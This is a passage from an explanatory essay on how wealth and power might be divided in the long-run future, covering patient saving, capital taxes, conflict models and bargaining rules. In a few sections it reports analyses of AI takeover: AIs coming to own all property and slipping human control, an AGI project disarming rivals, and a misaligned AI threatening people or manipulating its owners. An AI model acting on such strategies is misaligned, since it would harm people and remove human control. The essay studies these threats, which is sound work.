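| Returns are risky; everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities | How close the investment rule is to Kelly's |
| There is no risk; returns fall as capital accumulates; nobody can borrow against wages | Patience |
| People choose their saving and can insure fully; total consumption stays within limits | Patience, then accurate forecasts |
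| There is no risk; returns stay constant and growth continues | Patience and slow satiation |
| Larger fortunes earn higher returns | Starting wealth, among people who save and invest alike |

Saving can easily outweigh good investing. In the example above, a holder who stakes 20 percent of their wealth on each bet and spends 1 percent after it sees their wealth grow by about 1 percent per bet in a typical run. An overcautious holder who stakes only 10 percent but spends nothing sees theirs grow by 1.5 percent.

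### Who inherits the earth

Trammell and Patel combine these results to predict that the people who eventually hold most of the world's resources will be those who start out richest, are the most patient (or at least save as if they were), invest in the most Kelly-like way, and are the most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way. Commitment matters because a single generation of extravagant heirs can spend a fortune that would take centuries to become dominant.

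The result would be quite different if policy permanently limited inequality, for example by capping the highest income at a fixed multiple of the median. Extra saving would then stop helping, and a group could increase its share mainly by having more members. Trammell and Patel conclude that the groups with the highest birth rates would eventually hold most resources. By the same arithmetic as before, if everyone had equal holdings, a group with 1 percent of the population that grew one percentage point faster than the rest would hold as much as everyone else combined after 460 years. A cap on inequality therefore doesn't protect small value systems unless it comes with some limit on population growth or on each newcomer's claim on resources.

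Without a cap, owners who can avoid spending for a long time have the advantage. A family trust can leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older and stricter arrangement, one or two centuries ago. But Trammell and Patel expect such commitments to become easier again, partly because AI agents may be easier to bind to a policy than people.

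Foundations can also last indefinitely, although American law requires them to pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A foundation that pays out the minimum grows by less than 1 percent a year if it earns a 6 percent return. If it earned 100 percent, which Trammell and Patel treat as possible after full automation, it would grow by 90 percent a year, so the rule would hardly slow its growth.

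Caring about the far future gives a value system a reason to save. In the worked example, D wants distant resources, including those of the distant future, so it loses little by waiting. N wants good lives soon and has to spend to get them. In Patel's interview, Trammell gave total utilitarians as an example of people who might never have enough capital.

But the process doesn't select for concern about others. Trammell's other example was a person who wants to live forever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves. Patel added self-copying space probes, which would turn each solar system into more probes. All of these would gain from the same patience and then compete for the same galaxies.

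The economist Robin Hanson expects the same kind of selection. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human organisations manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at larger and longer ones. If competition continues long enough, he argues, it should produce organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and their advantage should let them dominate. He thinks this would be very good, because he sees neglect of the long run as the world's biggest problem today.

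Hanson explains that neglect partly through biology. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that each child carries only half of a parent's genes and so gets only half as much of the parent's attention. If generations are 30 years apart, halving concern with each generation is equivalent to an impatience of about 2.3 percent a year. A trust without this impatience, but otherwise the same, could grow from 1 percent of all wealth to half in about 200 years.

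One difficulty is that such trusts have had more than 200 years and have not taken over. Hanson points to related evidence in Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, where he notes that financial returns have long stayed well above growth rates. If patient investors owned most of the world's wealth, their saving should have narrowed that gap. He admits that the theory of market selection doesn't match observations very well.

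Trammell's explanation was that heirs squandered the great fortunes or foundations spent them. Patel added that before index funds existed, an heir who wanted to keep up with the economy had no easy way to do it. Imas was more doubtful about the motive, saying that people mostly pursue wealth for comfort and admiration and that the industrial magnates of the past ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough, and that some of today's richest people already seem to be exceptions. A few are enough arithmetically, but they must also keep the same aims for centuries, and there is very little evidence that any person or institution can.

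### How much depends on labour losing its share

The economist Brian Albrecht objects to the premise that labour's share of income will fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) writes that there are two ways this could happen. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital could grow without limit until wages were negligible beside it. He regards both as extreme cases, and thinks Trammell and Patel skip over the possibility of a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

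Growth can continue without limit only if the return on an additional machine always stays above a hurdle, however many machines already exist. The hurdle is the return that savers demand for waiting plus the value that machines lose each year. Rapid progress raises it, because better chips next year reduce the value of this year's. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine has to earn more than 33 percent a year. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level and stop growth.

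Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht applies the usual economic tools to a world they no longer fit. If machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, he argues, it makes little sense to ask how readily firms will swap one for the other. The day after Albrecht's article appeared, Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay that defines full automation as a state where labour isn't necessary for producing what people value. Under this definition, people might still work, and their wages might even be very high.

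Albrecht's argument is stronger against the forecast about income than against the idea that the patient end up owning nearly everything. In Becker's economy, workers keep their wages, growth stops at a finite level, and the most patient family still ends up owning all the capital. Albrecht's basic model avoids that result only because it assumes every saver is equally patient. He mentions that patience might increase with wealth, which would presumably make ownership more concentrated. If capital includes claims to galaxies, a large labour share would protect people's living standards but give them little say over the galaxies.

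### AIs as owners

Zvi mainly objects that the essay assumes, without saying so, that humans will keep owning the capital. An AI instructed to maximise returns would presumably save and invest better than any human. He argues that AIs will end up with all property if the law lets them own it, and that the economy will have trouble functioning if it doesn't. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

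Whether property rights would survive is a separate problem. If they do, AIs that own property fit the theory well, because they spend little, never die and can keep to a policy. Patel argued similarly in the interview that competition would favour AIs, or firms that contain them, with an unlimited appetite for growth. Trammell and Patel's four traits would then accurately describe the winners, who might not be anyone's descendants.

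Zvi also doubts that inequality among humans would be much of a problem in such a world. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people own galaxies, provided he could enjoy it in peace. That view is natural for someone with saturating values, but a person with linear values who wanted those galaxies would have lost nearly everything they cared about. Zvi accepts that people have good reason to fear inequality when wealth turns into power.

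### Taxes and spending requirements

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They admit that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because saving would drive growth directly.

In the formula for g, a flat tax on capital income leaves the gap between two savers' growth rates almost unchanged. With a return of 10 percent and θ equal to 1, savers with impatience of 3 and 4 percent grow at 7 and 6 percent a year. A 20 percent tax on both savers' income cuts these rates to 5 and 4 percent, so the patient saver still grows one point faster. To close the gap, the state must tax the patient saver more heavily or give the revenue to the other saver. A 10 percent tax on the patient saver's income alone would be enough. The tax can therefore be fairly low, but the state has to keep imposing it on whoever is growing faster.

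Albrecht thinks the tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax. If the state takes half of all capital income, machines must earn 8 percent before tax, so firms use fewer of them and wages fall. The more easily machines replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it would not stop them from saving less. This is a serious objection to taxing capital while most people still live on wages. It is weaker once wages hardly matter, when the main harm would be slower growth.

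Other economists prefer to tax consumption, since that doesn't discourage saving. Zvi reports that one of them, Tom Holden, argues that only inequality in consumption matters. Responding in a January 2026 addition to the essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would be efficient in a simple model. But where large fortunes earn higher returns, it would still allow capital to become completely concentrated. This is a decisive weakness for the division of long-run resources, because an owner who saves for a million years pays almost no tax in the meantime. In the June interview, Patel described a version in which the government uses the revenue to buy shares for everybody. Trammell thought this would come close to redistributing the shares directly.

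Trammell and Patel also propose a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the one that already applies to foundations. If the state confiscates any shortfall, the rule amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. Zvi objects that it would cause enormous waste, and that on a cosmic scale owners might burn up much of the available matter and energy for no purpose. Trammell and Patel concede that the rule is clumsy and that some owners would try to count research and other activities that resemble investment as spending. The rule would also burden D the most, since D has good reasons to spend late, and N the least, since N wants to spend now anyway.

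Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances in particular. About half of what people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving relatively little. Zvi replies that in a world this advanced, the very rich may not die. Foundations and perpetual trusts can also last indefinitely, and they are among the holders most likely to dominate.

Taxing land and other natural resources can't drive them away, but they earn only about 5 percent of world income now. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent once robot factories and solar panels fill the available space. By then, as Zvi points out, a tax on natural resources would be much the same as a tax on wealth.

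Every version of the tax needs someone able to collect it. If capital earns 5 percent a year and owners send all new investment to a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as a higher-tax neighbour that started with the same amount in about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year. The low-tax country might soon be too strong for the others to punish. Trammell and Patel add that capital could move to international waters or outer space, where no state has jurisdiction, and Zvi asks how anyone would collect a tax from the owner of a distant galaxy.

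## Force and the advantage of an early lead

Saving and investing raise a holder's share only if others respect its property. Where nobody enforces property rights, holders keep what they can defend, and those with a large share can use it to take more.

### From strength to a share

Economists model fights with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. In the most common version, a side that commits a against a rival's b wins with probability

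p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive strength is. When m is small, luck matters a lot. As m grows, the stronger side wins more reliably, and in the limit it always wins.

| Resources committed | Stronger side wins if m = 1 | If m = 2 | If m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 75 against 25 | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 90 against 10 | 90% | 98.8% | 99.998% |

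No one knows which column would describe a war over the solar system. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in their survey of the field, *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of these functions even for ordinary wars.

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that p can mean either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that the side wins. A holder with linear values who doesn't mind risk would find a 60 percent chance of everything and a 60 percent share equally good in advance, but only the share leaves both sides with something.

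In the worked example, trade can leave N and D with 100 points each. If they fight for everything instead, the winner scores 101 and the loser 0. D therefore does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 100/101, which requires (a/b)^m to be above 100. With m = 1, D needs 100 times N's strength, the same lead in ownership at which it began to dominate the market. With m = 2 it needs 10 times, and with m = 5 only about 2.5 times. Even then, if the war destroyed more than 1 percent of all resources, D would do worse than by trading.

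Rivals for the same resource have far more to fight over. Suppose D and E hold 60 and 40 percent of the distant resources, and m is 5. Fighting for the whole raises D's expected share from 60 to 88 percent. D would still gain on average if the war destroyed 30 percent of the galaxies.

The formula has one odd property. A side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other commits, so neither side can safely disarm. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a second formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two forces:

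p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

He thought the first formula suited an open battlefield with full information, and the second suited places with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Under the second formula, the weaker side can keep something without fighting. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and k is 0.04. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, while the other commits none and still keeps 7 percent of the prize.

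Under the second formula, the weaker side's chance of winning also falls when both forces grow in proportion. With k at 0.04, a force of 60 beats a force of 40 about 69 percent of the time. If both forces become ten times larger and k stays the same, the stronger side wins 99.97 percent of the time.

### When the poorer side gains

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that the poorer side in a power struggle often gains on the richer one because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He used this to explain why politics often moves income from the rich to the poor.

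In a simple version by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the two sides fight over a pool of everything they produce. Suppose one side starts with 60 units, the other with 40, and m is 1. Each then puts 25 units into weapons. This takes 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 62 percent of the poorer side's, but it makes them equally strong, so each can expect half the pool. The pool contains only 50 units, so each side expects 25, which is less than it would have had in peace.

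The table solves the same equations for other values of m and for a more unequal start.

| m | 60/40 start: richer side's expected share of the pool | Size of the pool | 90/10 start: richer side's expected share of the pool | Size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 68% | 68 |
| 2 | 50% | 33 | 83% | 68 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 90% | 69 |
| 5 | 55% | 18 | 95% | 72 |

The two sides end up equal only if their starting resources are close enough. The richer side can start with up to three times as much as the poorer one when m = 1, but only 1.4 times as much when m = 5. Beyond that limit, the poorer side puts everything it has into weapons and still can't match its rival. Even so, a side that starts with 90 percent increases its share only if m is above about 3.

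The paradox also requires that all production be open to seizure and that the richer side care about what it gives up to arm itself. A rich side that could protect its production, or cared only about winning, would do much better. Higher productivity can even be a handicap, because a more productive side gives up more output for each weapon it buys, so it may buy fewer and end up with less power.

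Patience, which helps a holder build up wealth, can also make war more attractive. Suppose two equal sides divide 100 units a year, and each has to spend 20 on weapons to protect its half, which leaves it 30. A war would destroy this year's output but give the winner all 100 units in every later year, with no further need for weapons. Because the sides are equal, each can expect an average of 50 a year after the war. A side that looks only one year beyond the war prefers to settle, but one that looks further ahead prefers to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this kind of reasoning to explain how well-informed, rational parties could choose war. This reasoning is worrying for a division meant to last billions of years.

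### How a lead widens

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. The lead widens if the larger economy grows faster because it is larger. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to size:

dA/dt = kA², so A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

Output then becomes infinite at time 1/(kA₀), which comes sooner for whoever starts with more. When a leader that began at 60 reaches that point, a follower that began at 40 has only tripled, to 120.

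| Part of the time to infinity that has passed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 99.5% | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

No real economy can become infinite, so the result depends on how much output can grow before it reaches physical limits. The leader ends with 86 percent of the total if its output can grow only tenfold, and 99 percent if it can grow 200-fold. Most of the change comes late, and halfway through, the leader has only twice as much as the follower.

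The cost of building power can also widen a lead. Papazyan (2025), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models players who invest in power at a cost that rises steeply the faster they build it. When one player is well ahead, this cost keeps the others from catching up, and the society moves towards dictatorship. It also keeps closely matched players from pulling away from each other.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

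In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the growth formula to AI. If machines can do all mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then keep speeding up until a leading country produced over 99 percent of world output, without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. His argument also depends on output doubling at least every couple of years, though he thinks advanced technology could shorten the doubling time to weeks.

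Trade among other countries raises the share of world output that a country needs to outgrow them. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and a larger bloc can outgrow a smaller one. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output before it could safely forgo trade with the rest. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent exceeds 100 percent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

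No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left world trade would hurt its economy. If it cut itself off from the Dutch firm ASML, for example, it would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. But if output later doubles every year or even every week, the leading country would soon make up the loss, and it could get better terms by threatening to leave.

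The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy technology the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they caught up during the twentieth century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. American AI companies would also earn most by selling their services to factories and workers abroad. An AI might then help a German factory build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks such a ban could happen if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of allies extended today's limits on chip exports.

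A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagreed, arguing that once AIs do the research, no human will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get inside. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a better answer to worries about leaks than about sales, since a buyer can still take a robot apart.

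A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 51 of 100 equal owners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Owners who foresee this might refuse to join the bloc. A shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold it together, and a single country could use its government to stop a breakaway. Davidson is unsure whether any country or bloc would pass 90 percent.

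Davidson thinks it less likely that one company could do it. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would need its capital to double every month. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because he expected capital to take about a year to double soon after human-level AI. He later added that a burst of rapid software progress might come first, which would improve the company's chances.

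### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder take over the world. A singleton, another of his terms, is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A party with a decisive advantage could create a singleton, but countries could also create one by agreement. One value system doesn't have to dominate a singleton, because the single authority could protect a division of resources among many value systems.

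Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) might become a world government in practice. The project's board would probably decide what the AI was for and how it should behave. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also sabotage rival projects, or seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out. Others would then depend on the project choosing to give power back.

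Forethought calls all this speculative and says it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it happens inside one project. A company's project is the easiest to stop, because its government can watch the company and take control by force. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to restrain. Countries left out might steal the AI or bomb the project if they feared domination, so Forethought recommends offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

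The kind of project greatly affects how many value systems have any influence. Forethought points out that moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million. Expanding that coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies the number only by about 80.

### Whether others can copy the winner

If others can copy whatever makes a party successful, its advantage shouldn't last. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1 percent. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy whatever the AI does, all 100 parties should end with equal influence, so humans should keep 99 percent. For example, if the AI makes money, a group's own AI could do the same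 and put the money in the group's account. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group with similar resources has one that gains about as much influence and lets the group decide later how to use it.

Copying a rival's strategy protects a majority more than a minority. Christiano notes that a large group can copy a small one, but a small group can't always copy a large one. A leader with 60 percent of the world economy could use its size in ways that no group with 40 percent could match. His argument therefore doesn't refute Davidson's, but it makes it harder to see how someone who starts with 1 percent could take everything.

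Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not learn how to make AI pursue their goals. If all powerful AIs pursue paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Institutions could cause a similar problem if the most effective ones pursue simple measures of success that nobody really values. Values may also change between generations, so people could keep control of their resources while their original values lose influence.

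Several exceptions come from human weakness. An AI can threaten people with a plague that would not harm the AI itself. If a group's AI acts on whatever its owners want, rivals can try to manipulate the owners instead of fighting the AI. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others.

Ruthlessness is also hard to copy. A party with 1 percent might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't make the same threat if it cares about the world. A reckless party can gamble with technologies that might cause extinction. Parties with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to combine than people who are still working out what they want. Christiano also says that much of our influence may run through simulations of civilisations like ours, but he sees no clear reason for this to break the assumption.

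His last exception matters most for N and D. If an AI with 1 percent of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, and humans with 99 percent spend only a tenth of theirs on it, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. N, which wants to use resources soon, would lose influence over the future to D in the same way. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that the majority could partly reverse by taxing savers. In the comments, Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be enormous if people would later wish they had cared more about the long term. He also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand.

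Christiano concludes that the assumption is false but close enough to the truth to be useful. On the post's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that it is a good enough approximation, and 18 of them put it below 50 percent.

### How long leads in AI last

Leads in AI have been short so far. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months. Companies may lead for longer than individual models, because a company can replace its own model at the top. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind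 the best closed ones, on average.

These figures suggest that rivals can match new methods quickly. But the value of a short lead depends on how fast the parties are growing. The table shows how far ahead a party would be if a rival started later from the same size and grew at the same rate.

| Time the economy takes to double | Lead of seven weeks | Lead of four months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times as large | 1.3 times |
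| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | more than 100,000 times |

If output doubles in a year, a seven-week lead means only 10 percent more output, which wins 61 percent of fights even when m is 5. If output doubles in a month, the same lead wins over 99 percent. So the short leads of recent years are reassuring only if AI doesn't speed up industry very much. Also, the index measures how well models do on tests, so a company could fall behind on it while controlling far more chips and factories than its rivals.

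### First claims in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead could seize the rest and so control more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether this would increase the leader's share. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to take only 60 percent of space, especially if the others realised what they stood to lose. But even a proportional claim could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country has 90 percent of world output because it is ahead in technology, others will catch up once there is nothing left to discover, unless the leader has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system.

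Self-copying machines give another reason to go first. Suppose a party sends up a small factory that doubles in size every month, and a rival sends an identical one a year later. By then the first factory is 4,096 times as large as the second. If both keep growing at this rate until they have used all the available material, the first party gets more than 99.9 percent of it. The rival could catch up by sending 4,096 factories instead of one, which a large economy might well afford if each factory is cheap. A rival only a month late would need to send just two, so closely monitoring what others are building in space, and responding quickly, would remove much of the advantage.

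A head start matters less for distant galaxies than for nearby stars. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light would get there 600,000 years sooner than one traveling at 80 percent, so it could leave thousands of years later and still arrive long before the slower one. On a trip to the nearest star, the faster probe would gain only about a year. A party that wanted to secure the far galaxies by moving early would therefore have to stop others from launching faster probes later.

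An early leader would find it difficult to keep rivals from reaching other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending probes to all reachable galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. A rival with a thousandth of that output could do it in 250 days, while one with only the sunlight that reaches Earth would need more than 680,000 years. A leader could therefore keep a rival confined to Earth out of most galaxies just by holding the rest of the Sun's energy, but it would have to use force against anyone with even a small foothold in space.

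### Distance and defence

Garfinkel and Skaperdas model the defender's advantage by multiplying each side's strength by a factor. The parameter m measures how decisive strength is. Suppose a defender would win 80 percent of fights against an equal attacker. If the defender has 40 units of strength and the attacker has 60, the defender wins 73 percent of the time when m is 1 but only 35 percent when m is 5. A strong defensive position can make up for a moderate gap in strength, but less so when strength is more decisive.

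Distance probably helps the defender. Hionis's *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance* models two warlords at opposite ends of a line and finds that the one closer to the fighting hires fewer warriors and produces more. An attacker from another star must carry its weapons across light years, while the defender can use the energy and material around it. An attacker 100 light years away also sees the defender as it was 100 years ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it must wait a century more to learn whether they worked.

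Faster weapons help the attacker by giving the defender less warning. A missile that travels 100 light years at half the speed of light arrives a century after the light from its launch, which gives a defender that sees the launch a century to prepare. At 99 percent of light speed, the warning shrinks to about a year, and a laser beam gives none. New settlements would be especially vulnerable because they would have few defenses when a second party arrived. Nobody has tested any of this, and a model of warlords on a line is weak evidence about interstellar war.

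Distance also protects small holders from large ones. If D owned every galaxy outside the Local Group, almost all of its resources would be millions of light years from N, so any force sent from there would take millions of years to arrive. Until then, N would only need to be strong enough to resist the forces D kept nearby.

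## Bargaining, fallback positions and threats

Wars waste resources, so two sides that can foresee how a war would end can usually find a settlement that both prefer. Often there are many such settlements, and the sides disagree about which to choose. Economists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the outcomes the sides could agree on and their fallbacks, meaning what each gets if they don't agree. Each side's fallback is its starting share if a court protects property, or what it can expect from a fight if nobody does.

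A party with a better fallback can hold out for more. How much more depends on whether the parties want the same things and whether one can worsen the other's fallback.

### Two rules for dividing the gains

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He asked what agreement they should expect to reach, and set four conditions:

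- No other available outcome is better for both.
- The units of each person's scores don't matter. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten changes nothing.
- If the two are in exactly the same position, they gain equally.
- If they lose some options they would not have chosen anyway, they still choose the same outcome.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the outcome that gives the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks. For N and D, with fallbacks F_N and F_D, they maximise

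(U_N − F_N) × (U_D − F_D)

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own scores, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill added a box to the deal, the gains would be 8 and 6, and the product only 48. The two scores have no common unit, so they don't show whether Bill did better than Jack.

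Without the condition of equal treatment, the rule allows unequal weights. The parties then maximise

(U_N − F_N)^(1 − a) × (U_D − F_D)^a

where a is D's weight, between 0 and 1. When a is one half, this is Nash's original rule.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes the main alternative. It replaces Nash's fourth condition with the requirement that a side should not end up with less when new options raise the most it could get and leave the most the other side could get unchanged. Nash's rule can violate this requirement. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made if the other had stayed at its fallback.

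### N and D at the table

Suppose D's fallback is a share s of all resources, and N's is the rest. D's fallback is then worth 101s to D, and N's is worth 101(1 − s) to N. If N takes all the near resources and D takes all the distant ones, D gains 100 − 101s over its fallback and N gains 101s − 1 over its own.

D could also ask for some of the near resources, but each extra point for D would cost N 100 points. Under Nash's rule, D gets them only if N's gain is more than 100 times as large as D's:

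101s − 1 > 100(100 − 101s), so s > 10,001 / 10,201, or about 98%

By the same reasoning, N gets some of the distant resources only if s is below about 2 percent. Between those limits, Nash's rule leads to full specialisation.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, power matters much sooner. For s between one half and 99 percent, the fraction of near resources that goes to D is

x = (2s − 1) / (100 − 99s)

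| D's fallback share | N's and D's fallbacks | Scores under Nash's rule | Scores under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 and 50.5 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| 75% | 25.3 and 75.8 | 100 and 100 | 98.1 and 100.02 |
| 90% | 10.1 and 90.9 | 100 and 100 | 92.7 and 100.07 |
| 98% | 2.0 and 99.0 | 100 and 100 | 67.8 and 100.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 and 99.99 | 51.0 and 100.5 | 50.8 and 100.5 |

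At 90 percent, D gets about 7 percent of the near resources under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Full specialisation would give N 99.9 percent of its largest possible gain and D only 91 percent. To bring both to 91.7 percent, N must give up 7.3 points, of which D can use only 0.07. Despite this large loss, the outcome is still efficient in the economist's sense that no other would be better for both.

Under Nash's rule, N needs a fallback of about twice the 1/101 starting share that was enough to buy all the near resources in a competitive market. If D counts every galaxy equally, N needs only about one part in 180 million.

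Both rules are idealised, and real bargainers might settle on something else. But there is some reason to take Nash's rule seriously as a forecast. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reviews models in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejected offer carries a small risk that talks break down. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the agreed terms approach those given by Nash's rule.

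In a version of the model where delay hurts the parties, the more patient side gets better terms. If offers follow each other quickly, the result is Nash's rule with weights inversely proportional to impatience. A party with an impatience of 1 percent a year, facing one with 3 percent, has a weight of three quarters. Even a weight of three quarters makes no difference between N and D, because with equal fallbacks D would need a weight above 99 percent to get any near resources. If D had a fallback of 90 percent, it would need a weight of about 91 percent, so N would have to be at least ten times as impatient as D.

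### Two sides that want the same thing

Between rivals, every change in power changes the division. Suppose D and E both want the distant resources and value them linearly. D would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. D can then expect 64 percent of the total from fighting, and E 16 percent. A settlement saves the 20 percent that war would destroy. Both rules split that evenly, so D gets 74 percent and E gets 26 percent.

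If p is D's chance of winning and c is the part that war would destroy, D's share is

p(1 − c) + c/2

The more a war would destroy, the better the weaker side, E, does in a settlement. If war would destroy nothing, D gets 80 percent, and neither side gains by settling instead of fighting. D's share falls to 65 percent if war would destroy half of everything, and to 50 percent if it would destroy everything.

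Patience affects the bargain between D and E, although it made no difference between N and D. If E is three times as impatient as D, D gets three quarters of what the settlement saves, which brings D's share to 79 percent.

To settle, the two sides must also roughly agree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, D puts its own chance of winning at 90 percent, and E puts its own at 50 percent. D will accept no less than 72 percent of the resources and E no less than 40 percent. These minimums add up to 112 percent, more than there is to divide. With a 20 percent loss from war, they can settle only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 125 percent.

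The split also depends on how quickly each side's wants saturate. Suppose D has linear values, E's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, and both get nothing if talks fail. Nash's rule then gives D two thirds, because E is less willing to risk getting nothing. If E's satisfaction rises only with the tenth root of its share, E gets just 9 percent, but it has 79 percent of the satisfaction it would get from everything. A value system with saturating values can therefore end up with few galaxies and still get most of what it wants.

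### Compromise instead of a race

Tomasik applied this reasoning to a race for control of the future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first controls artificial general intelligence can impose its values everywhere. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0.

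If the odds are even, each side can expect 50 from the race. But the ecologists may care more about species variety and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, keep some of every species, and supply lifelike robots or simulations. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this compromise at about 60, and they would get it for certain.

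For unequal odds he assumes a formula for what the two sides can achieve together. If the welfarists score W, the ecologists can score at most

100 − W²/100

If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88. The weaker side gains 14 points and the stronger side 8. The stronger side still ends up far ahead. Tomasik sees no way to stop compromises from reflecting power, even though this seems unfair.

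The size of the gain depends entirely on the assumed curve, and the 60 points are a guess. Some ecologists would surely not accept robots. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to have predators in his woods and said he would be less pleased with robot predators.

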